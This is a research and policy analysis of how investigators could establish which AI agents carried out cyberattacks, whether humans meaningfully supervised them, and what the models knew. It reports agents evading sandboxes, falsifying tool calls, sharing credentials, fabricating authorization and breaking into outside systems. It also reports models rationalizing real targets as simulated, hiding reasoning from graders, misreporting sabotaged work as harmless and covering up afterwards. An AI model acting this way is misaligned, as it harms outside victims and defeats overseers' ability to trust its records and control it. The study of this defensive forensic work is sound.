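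The falsification took place between the model's request and the machine meant to carry it out. The request in the transcript should therefore be what the model wrote, and an investigator can still test which model wrote it. But the investigator can't assume that the command ran or that the result was real. For example, the transcript might show an agent listing the files in a folder when it actually deleted them, or include a command that looks like an attack but never ran.

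Hugging Face's logs are valuable because they came from the victim's side of the intrusion. If a transcript and the victim's server both recorded the same command at about the same time, the entry is very unlikely to be false. The transcripts also help because they show the steps an agent had to take to prepare a falsification. An investigator can rely on tool calls from before those steps and look for outside confirmation of later ones.

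The main account of the intrusion does not depend on any one transcript, so falsified calls in 7% of them are not enough to undermine it. A dispute over a single model's part, however, could depend on one transcript. In OpenAI's account, only one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server. If that agent's transcript contained falsified calls, they would matter to a lawyer however reliable the other 93% of transcripts were.

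When a model was given a falsified result, a good record keeps both the false version and the true one. A replay has to include the false version because the model reacted to it, and anyone working out the damage needs the true one.

### What the outside researchers could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the study period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards in May and the takeover of the package service on July 19. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI rebuilt the service. OpenAI says it preserved the old copy's storage on July 5, so some of the erased messages may still exist.

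For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors and succeeded with three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the original set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied the transcripts from agents that had used the board, almost 1,200 in total, some of which the researchers already had.

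The researchers did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. If they had stopped after the second, their report would have left this out without anyone hiding it. They could measure what was missing because they could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board. An investigator who has only a developer's selection of transcripts cannot make that comparison.

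Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, including reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

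The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Having another company's model read the transcripts too would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have refused to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. The researchers also could not question the internal model, which OpenAI had encrypted.

OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, and it limited the researchers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it, but readers cannot verify this.

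METR's later agreement with Anthropic gives METR more access for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of that incident.

### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

The researchers at OpenAI at least knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, while Anthropic had to find out whether there had been any attacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

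After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. It had meant to cover every hacking exercise in which Claude could have reached the internet, but it relied on AI agents for the search and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, and the January incident was among them. A more careful reading of the 141,006 runs would not have found it, because they did not include its transcript.

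Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious.

With so few real cases, even a very accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms to find seven runs. Making the reviewer less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase the risk of missing a real incident.

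The search found the four known incidents again, but this is only modest evidence that it would have found a fifth, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. A better test would plant realistic fake incidents of several kinds and count how many the search finds. The first pass could also miss an agent that did all its damage inside the company's own network.

A model's reasoning can also mislead AI reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. GPT-5.6 Sol had made a similar mistake when it adopted the viewpoint of agents at OpenAI. A reviewer that sees only the actions would avoid this problem but lose the reasoning as evidence.

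### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, but they cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

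These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A hacking test isn't on the list, so the articles would not have required any of OpenAI's records even if they had been in force. The retailer's system for chasing late payments probably isn't listed either.

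Even where the articles apply, their requirements are limited. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not mention raw reasoning or, for most systems, specify the fields a log must contain. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, by which time a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence.

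Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most heavily regulated general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. It does not require them to keep every transcript.

California's SB 53 has no such requirement either. A developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the full version for five years, but the act sets no retention period for transcripts. In the United States, companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its materials on the intrusion. Neither helps with data that a reset erased or that a company deleted before it knew anything was wrong.

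### Logs that agents cannot alter

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. A common way to make changes detectable is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

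In a hash-chained log, altering entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. An outside party that holds the hash of entry 1,000 can therefore detect a change to any of the first 1,000 entries. That hash has to be kept where the agents cannot reach it, because anyone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on.

The researchers' copy of the message board at OpenAI dates from July 20, about a week after agents obtained administrator credentials for the service that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably did not materially alter the board, but could not rule it out. Saving a hash of the board elsewhere every hour would have let them check all but the most recent messages for changes.

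However, a hash chain protects only what the log receives, so it would have preserved the falsified tool results unchanged. To expose them, OpenAI would have needed a separate record of which commands ran, made by software the agents didn't control. That would have been hard, because some agents had taken full control of the virtual machine their container ran in.

Developer B's server could digitally sign each output from E, together with the model version, the time and a hash of the input. The retailer could then prove that B had supplied that command, even if B later deleted its own copy. But a signature doesn't prove that the signed information is true, so B could still sign a false version number.

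Some of the agents began signing their messages on their own initiative on July 13, after one had accidentally impersonated another. By the end of the day, 19 of them had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but nothing linked a key to a particular run or model. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

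The records would be better if the operator gave every run its own identifier and credential, required that credential for every message or download, and recorded which model the run used. The agents at OpenAI shared credentials freely, so the operator would also have to tie each credential to one container so that other agents could not use it.

| Measure | What it would have proved about the intrusion | What it would not have proved |
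|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with copies of the hashes held elsewhere | Whether anyone had altered the board before July 20 | Whether an entry was true when an agent wrote it |
| Sending each entry to outside storage immediately | What agents did just before a reset | What happened on machines that sent no entries |
| Recording commands outside the agents' control | Which tool calls were false, and what ran instead | Why the agent issued them |
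| Outputs signed by the model's server | Which model OpenAI's server recorded for each output | Whether the command ran or did any damage |
| A separate credential for each run | Which run posted a message or used the package service | Whose idea the run was following |

If OpenAI could have added only one of these measures before July, keeping a command log outside the agents' control would probably have helped most, because with any of the others the falsified tool calls would still have looked genuine. Separate credentials would have been much easier to set up, and would have spared the researchers most of the work of tracing each message to its author.

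## Showing that no human was meaningfully in control

In the retailer example, nobody at the company was watching on the night of the break-in. That was an assumption, and a real investigator would have to prove it. Under the state laws, a frontier model's cyberattack counts as autonomous conduct only if it happened with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Even a perfect log of E's commands would not settle this, because it would record only what E did, not whether anyone was paying attention.

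### Whose oversight counts

SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight matters. In AGORA's copy, the next item on its list covers a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user". The oversight item has no such phrase, which suggests that oversight by anyone can count.

"Anyone" is too broad, because the human presumably has to be on the model's side, with the authority to stop or redirect it. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, a maintainer of the open-source project refused the agent's malicious code, and Hugging Face's staff eventually locked OpenAI's agents out. Both interventions mattered a great deal, but if a victim's resistance counted as control, the clause would stop applying as soon as a victim fought back.

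Counting only the developer's oversight would cause the opposite problem. Developer B can't watch every customer, so nearly everything its customers' agents do would count as unsupervised, even where an engineer at the customer reads each command. It makes more sense to ask who could have controlled the model at the time. For P, E and R that was mainly the retailer. Whether developer B has to report may therefore depend on how closely another company's employee was supervising the model, which B usually can't know.

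### Power, knowledge and intervention

Almost every operator can stop its agents by turning off the computers. If that power counted as meaningful control, the clause would almost never apply. Requiring an actual intervention would be too strict, because the clause lists oversight and supervision separately from intervention, and a supervisor who is content with the work has no reason to intervene.

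An intermediate reading best fits the phrase "meaningfully in control." Oversight is meaningful if someone knew roughly what the model was doing, had the time and authority to stop it, and decided whether to let it continue. The person must have known this while the model was acting, not the next morning, or must have approved beforehand a plan that covered what the model went on to do.

Whether a human was meaningfully in control is a separate question from who chose the goal. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes the agent in the UK incident as acting "all without human instruction", but conduct can be instructed and still unsupervised. If a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank's customers and then goes to bed, the criminal has chosen the goal but nobody supervises the theft, so the clause can apply. Conversely, an engineer who watches an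 agent leave its task and enter a stranger's server, and lets it continue, has supervised conduct that nobody ordered.

### Records of human involvement

| Record | What would suggest real supervision | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages | Corrections that respond to what the model has just done | An opening instruction shows only the goal |
| Approval prompts | Refusals, edits, and enough time to read | A click doesn't show that anyone read the request |
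| Alerts | Who opened the alert, what it showed them and what they decided | The alert may concern different conduct, or reach someone who can't stop the run |
| Permission settings | Which actions needed a person's consent | Agents may find a way around the settings |
| Duty rosters and logins | Whether anyone was at work | A person at work may be doing something else |

An investigator should check the rosters to find out who was on duty. OpenAI's first security alert about its agents (June 27), the first commands on Hugging Face's servers (July 11) and the start of the UK agents' unsanctioned activity (July 25) all fell on Saturdays, though that may be a coincidence.

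Approval logs need the most care. Suppose the retailer had required an employee to approve each of E's commands, and the break-in was a script of 600 words, which takes more than two minutes to read at an ordinary speed. If the employee approved it after three seconds, they didn't read it, so a short response time is good evidence against supervision. A long response time is only weak evidence of supervision, because an employee who took ten minutes may have been doing something else. An employee's past refusals are more informative. A company can also test its approvers by occasionally sending them a request that any attentive person would refuse.

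Approval by a second model, such as R, isn't human oversight. The word "human" in SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause looks deliberate, because a separate provision, which requires large developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", doesn't mention humans. Some systems combine model and human review. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions, then either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm. A human reviews the call only if the model asks for confirmation and somebody reads the request.

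The clause can penalize good engineering. OpenAI eventually wants monitoring that shuts down severely misbehaving models with no human involved. Such a system might be much safer than relying on a tired employee to approve actions, but if it failed, the clause would treat the model as unsupervised.

Agents can also produce what looks like a record of approval. During the July intrusion, one agent paused because it recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside its instructions. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one reasoned "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. The agents also vetoed one another's plans, so an investigator searching the transcripts would find many signs of authorization and would need to check whether each one came from a person.

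### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, judging by the pace, volume and pattern of its requests.

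Anthropic's accompanying announcement applies the same figure to the whole campaign, which probably overstates Claude's share. People built the scaffold, and in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes that as the hardest part. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, also doubted the 90% figure and called the attack "a hybrid model".

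The share of the work that humans did doesn't show whether they were in control. A judge who signs a search warrant does far less work than the officers who search the house, but still controls whether the search happens. The attackers chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, including whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. Klein said that Claude did not start testing a target's defenses until a human had reviewed what it had found. The group also mostly kept office hours and took weekends off, which suggests that the work depended on people being there.

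Anthropic describes the same operation as having "human supervision" and "minimal human oversight", and there is some support for both descriptions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. That is 1% to 17% of the time Claude spent, enough to read a summary but not to check the work. Claude also wrote the summary, and it frequently overstated its findings. But these overstatements gave the attackers a strong reason to read carefully, since a false report could waste their time.

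In a second example, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database. It created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the results before the operator reviewed anything. The clause refers to a cyberattack rather than its individual steps, and people controlled the attack as a whole. On Anthropic's description, the campaign would therefore fall outside the clause, although nobody supervised the creation of the account, which would matter if "conduct" meant each separate act. The campaign also took place before SB 53 came into force. Anthropic's description is hard to check. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, noted that the public still doesn't know "how often humans had to intervene".

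### OpenAI's early alerts

Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. But staff had seen parts of what led up to it:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board, as well as cases of disallowed internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
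- On July 5, after the package service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize on July 5 that the message board existed, though responders had identified one on June 27. An alert log showing that "OpenAI" knew something may therefore be weak evidence that the people able to act on it knew.

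The advice on June 27 was arguably meaningful oversight of what the agents had done up to then, because people had looked at the activity, understood its main features and let the test continue. It is much harder to treat the advice as oversight of the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. The attack was different conduct, against another company, and nobody had considered it.

Despite the intervention on July 5, agents had regained internet access by July 8. A failed attempt to control the agents before the attack does not count as control during it. OpenAI was also not running the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. So the intrusion very probably meets this part of the clause.

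Outsiders have checked little of this, because OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were outside the scope agreed with Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or who made the final decision. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its public statement that they "should have", a difference that could matter legally.

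OpenAI's new procedures would leave better evidence. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The time of the page, who answered it and what they decided would show fairly precisely when human oversight began.

### The UK institute's late detection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its test without monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

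This case is the easiest to divide by time. For about three days nobody supervised what the agents did on the internet, and then people intervened quickly and effectively. The earlier conduct still counts as unsupervised. Otherwise the clause would cover only attacks that nobody on the model's side ever stopped, and a developer could escape it by noticing the attack before it ended.

It is less clear whether anyone was meaningfully in control during the last hour. Staff knew that something was wrong and were trying to stop it, but an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. If most of the harm had happened then, the institute could reasonably have claimed that staff intervened meaningfully, even though they were too late to help the victims.

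### When a human supervises one model but not another

Suppose an employee of the retailer approves a plan in which P asks only for the settlement records, and E then breaks in to get them. The employee supervised P but didn't know what E was doing. On the executor reading, the attack was E's conduct, which nobody supervised, so the clause applies. On the planner reading, it was P's conduct, and the employee supervised P, so the clause arguably doesn't apply.

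If the plan had included the break-in, the employee would have approved the attack, and it would be hard to call E's commands unsupervised as long as E kept to the plan. If E then broke into a second company, the approval wouldn't cover that. The test is whether a human supervised the choice to break in, whichever model made it, so oversight of one model should not excuse everything the others do.

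The attackers in the 2025 campaign used a similar structure. Claude divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to other copies of Claude, while the humans approved each move to the next phase. If the attackers had used another company's model for the small tasks, that company might have found only Claude's instructions in its records. It could easily have concluded that no human was involved.

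### Who benefits from nominal supervision

If the retailer's employee approved the break-in without reading what they were approving, developer B would want the approval to count, because the attack would then be supervised and B would have nothing to report under this clause. The retailer, which has the log, would want to show that the approval meant nothing, because a record of its own employee authorizing the attack would look very bad if the payment processor sued.

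A developer that runs its own agents has both interests at once. OpenAI could argue that its staff were overseeing the agents on June 27, but this would amount to admitting that they knew about the agents' behavior and let it continue. That admission could be far more expensive than filing a confidential report. OpenAI has publicly described the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Directing an action isn't the same as overseeing it, so the company still has a little room to argue about supervision later.

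### Whether a strict reading leaves the clause empty

A developer might argue for a stricter reading in which "no" means none, so any human involvement takes the conduct outside the clause. The drafting history supports this argument a little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes a July draft that covered certain crimes committed "with limited human intervention". By September, legislators had changed "limited" to "no meaningful" and extended the condition to cyberattacks. The committee's September analysis lists narrower definitions among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

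New York's bill changed in the same direction before legislators adopted California's wording. The State Senate's first version also referred to "limited human intervention", and a later one to "no meaningful human intervention". Legislators in both states evidently wanted a narrower test than "limited".

The counter-argument is that under the strict reading the clause would almost never apply, because a person starts nearly every run, chooses its settings and could shut it down. The strict reading also gives no effect to the word "meaningful". The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, omits that word and describes conduct "with no human oversight". A compliance officer who followed the summary might think that one unread approval counted as oversight.

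| What counts as meaningful oversight | 2025 espionage campaign | Intrusion into Hugging Face | UK test before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could have shut the model down | Overseen | Overseen | Overseen |
| Someone knew roughly what it was doing and could have stopped it | Overseen | Not overseen | Not overseen |
| Someone approved or corrected each harmful act | Not overseen | Not overseen | Not overseen |

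The first test excludes the UK agents even though nobody had watched them for three days. The last test would treat a spy as absent even if the spy approved every phase of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with legislators' rejection of the word "limited". That leaves the middle test, although people will disagree about how much "roughly" requires.

The strict reading would leave the clause on autonomous conduct almost empty, and the separate clause on evading control wouldn't cover every case left out. It probably would cover the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox. But it wouldn't cover the attack by P, E and R, because they evaded nobody and used the tools and access that the retailer had given them. If the clause on autonomous conduct doesn't apply to their attack, nothing else on the list does.

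## What a model knew and intended

Once an investigator has shown that nobody supervised a model, they need little or no evidence about the model's state of mind to prove a cyberattack, but they do need it to prove theft or extortion. In one of the incidents that Anthropic studied, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and spent part of the run looking for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It failed, but suppose it had emptied a stranger's digital wallet. A human who did that knowing the coins belonged to someone else would be a thief, but one who sincerely believed the wallet was a prop in a training exercise would not be, because they could not have intended to deprive an owner they thought was imaginary.

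### What theft and extortion require

A thief has to know, roughly, that the property belongs to someone else and that the owner hasn't agreed to part with it. A genuine mistake about either is usually a defense. In California, a person who honestly believes they have a right to the property generally lacks the intent for theft, even if the belief is unreasonable. Extortion requires making a threat in order to obtain something. But a person can be guilty of some forms of murder without wanting anyone to die, if they knowingly ignore a serious danger to life.

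An investigator can use records and experiments to examine whether the model's input contained evidence that the target was real, whether its output reflected that evidence, whether it acted differently when the evidence changed, and what it kept working towards when it met an obstacle. These findings are the nearest available substitutes for knowledge and purpose, and they can support different conclusions. The investigator doesn't have to settle whether the model has beliefs or wishes in the human sense.

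### The claim Anthropic withdrew

All four incidents happened during hacking exercises that one outside partner had built for Anthropic. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, which was false, and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's live database | Simulated |
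| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analyzed in depth |

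On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this account, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

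The new account is less flattering to the company, which makes it somewhat more credible. But Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. A model could be reckless in Anthropic's sense without any sign that it had noticed the risk, and even legal recklessness is generally not enough for theft.

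### Reading the chain of thought

The obvious place to look for what a model knew is its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Mythos 5's chain of thought contains something close to an admission. PyPI is the public site from which most Python software is installed, and at action 81 the model noted that the site's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it reasoned that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, and continued.

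That passage is good evidence that the model could state the rule it was about to break, and that the possibility of breaking it had come up. It is much weaker evidence that the model had concluded the site was real. The first half of the passage therefore supports blaming the model, while the second half counts against doing so.

To test whether the model's interpretation was reasonable, Anthropic showed the result of each tool call to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and took no position on the other 27%.

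The gap is striking, but part of it is probably excusable. The copies were asked directly about each result, while the original model was busy with a task. The original had also started in an environment that really was simulated, with instructions that wrongly ruled out internet access. This partly excuses mistaking real results for simulated ones at first. The excuse weakens as the model sees more real results, especially since Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

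Anthropic and the researchers it cites have also found that models don't write down everything that influences them. In the spring, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank IST, described a training episode with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the software grading it, but left that reasoning out of its scratchpad. An investigator who had only the scratchpad would have missed the best evidence of intent.

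The text a model shows its user can be even less reliable. AISI tested models by placing them partway through sabotaging a piece of work, with reasoning about the sabotage already in their history. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented the work to the user as harmless, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. A customer such as the retailer, which often receives only the final answer or a summary, would have seen nothing incriminating in those cases.

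A summary of one model's reasoning can also include statements that came from the model writing the summary. When AISI's researchers reran the UK incident with summarized reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. The researchers think the separate model that writes the summaries added these refusals. One such refusal also appears in the original incident transcript. A lawyer could easily present it as proof that Mythos 5 knowingly did wrong, even though the summarizing model may have written it.

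### Asking a copy what it was doing

Investigators can't question the original run, but they can question copies of the model paused partway through that run, as Anthropic did when asking Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems.

Shortly after the model committed to uploading the malicious package, around action 70, about 88% of the answers acknowledged a possible real effect. The share fell to around 60% at action 170 and about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

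Criminal law generally requires the guilty state of mind to accompany the act, so an investigator has to decide which act matters. The evidence of what the model knew and intended favors it if the act is the publication, but is damaging if the act is the decision to publish. The decision seems the better moment to examine, because all of the model's next 1,300 actions were attempts to carry it out. A human who saw the risk, adopted the plan and then talked himself out of his doubts wouldn't get much sympathy.

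The answers also varied with how the question was asked, even when the evidence was the same. Copies acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases when asked normally, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. This difference may indicate concealment, as it would suggest in a human witness, but the word "private" also hints that there is something to confess, and models readily respond to such hints. Anthropic says the effect is not large. The model was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%).

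When a copy admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the copy withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. One copy had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new information. At least one of those two answers wasn't a sincere estimate, but the answers alone don't show which one, if either, was sincere.

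The method's main weakness is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. Asking "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from asking whether the model was connected to the real internet. A question can also introduce an idea that was absent from the original run. The answers therefore show what the model could conclude when prompted, but they don't establish that it had already reached that conclusion during the run.

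### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Anthropic went back to two early points in the run and edited the preceding evidence to make the environment look more real or more fake. It then let the model continue for five turns and counted the model's actions. Resampling edited transcripts in this way doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

At action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan, evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model described it as possibly real from about 11% to 88%. The share of runs in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At action 58, that share stayed between roughly 74% and 89%, whichever evidence the model received. The evidence changed how the model described the target but made no clear difference to its behavior.

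A much blunter intervention did work, in which Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The share of runs that uploaded the package by the original route fell to 0%, though in 22% the model looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is the best evidence in the model's favor, because the notice should not have mattered if the model had been trying to harm real people or had been wholly indifferent to them.

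Reminders about the scope of the task had a similar but short-lived effect. When the reminder was the last thing in the model's context, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues mainly because it has already been doing the same thing. That explanation fits poorly with criminal law's concept of intent. Persistence is normally evidence of purpose, but it may be closer to habit in a model when a reminder loses much of its effect within three turns.

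Even if we accept all these results, they would not prove that Mythos 5 knew its target was real, because they concern what the model would have done with better evidence. The traveler who takes the wrong suitcase by mistake has not committed theft, even if we can prove that he would have taken it knowing it was someone else's. We have learned only that he is dishonest. Similarly, resampling can show that a model is indifferent to whether its victims are real, which is an excellent reason not to trust it, but this does not establish what the model knew at the time.

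The experiments also have the limits of any replay. For example, the responses are simulated, and the model may simply continue a half-finished attack. Inserted evidence can look out of place too. Anthropic used models to classify most of the results, and it is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, each part of the network produces numbers called activations. Researchers can sometimes relate patterns in these numbers to concepts, so people may hope to learn from them what a model "really thought". Anthropic used two tools. The natural language autoencoder writes a paragraph describing an activation, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

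In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's text explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. The template lens showed activations associated with words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The written text expressed no doubt in either analysis.

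In one example directly relevant to theft, the model was looking for money and wrote that it did not control a certain wallet's key. It assumed that the simulation would provide cryptocurrency for players. The autoencoder described the same moment as involving a real, funded and unprotected wallet. If the model had emptied that wallet, this description would have been the closest thing available to evidence of a guilty mind.

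The autoencoder's descriptions would be poor evidence for a court. They can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the findings as inconclusive on their own. A description can also reflect what the model was reading, such as a page about a real wallet, without showing how the model interpreted it. The tool detected consistent signs of rationalization in 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 insisted that it was doing no harm. Anthropic points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just be an accurate account of the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

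For now, activations are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving anything. An investigator could use them to find the dozen moments in a run of 1,900 actions that are most worth a follow-up question or an edited rerun.

### Two models that made different mistakes

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, at least tried to find out where it was. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed replica. Some evidence supported this, such as a missing well-known storage site and some implausibly fast replies. But the model gave such signs too much weight. It treated 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy that saw each item alone judged 66% real.

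Much later the model recognized the name of a real company, labeled the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment for up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, although its conduct in the original run looks like that of someone correcting an honest mistake.

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If the same reasoning keeps the model going each time, it might never stop. Either way, the single recorded run gives too favorable an impression of the model, which is a good reason not to judge a model's character from one transcript. The run still counts for something, though, because when a legal question is about one occasion, it matters that a person stopped, however unlikely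 that was.

Replacing the company's name with an invented one reduced the rate from 5.5% to zero. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%. So the model's behavior depended on whether it had concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic gave the model a penalty-free way to end a task that had become impossible, it always used this option within four turns of finding its target gone. These results suggest that the model was strongly biased towards finishing its task but did not aim to harm outsiders.

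Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the attack was permitted because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network, and it almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

If the conduct is compared to theft, Mythos 5 was wrong about whether the property had an owner, while Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it had permission. Either mistake, if genuine, could be a defense for a human. An investigator who proves that a model knew its target was real must therefore also establish whether it believed it had permission. The case against Opus 4.7 would depend on this second question, and the resampling results count in its favor because the model responded to the information it had lacked.

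### The October analyses of the UK incident

In August, AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent in the British incident had understood that its actions were real. After someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to make it seem harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Jurors often take such a cover-up as a sign of guilt, and this one proves that the agent meant to deceive the project's maintainer. It does not settle whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person, because a player in a hacking game would also hide from the opposing side.

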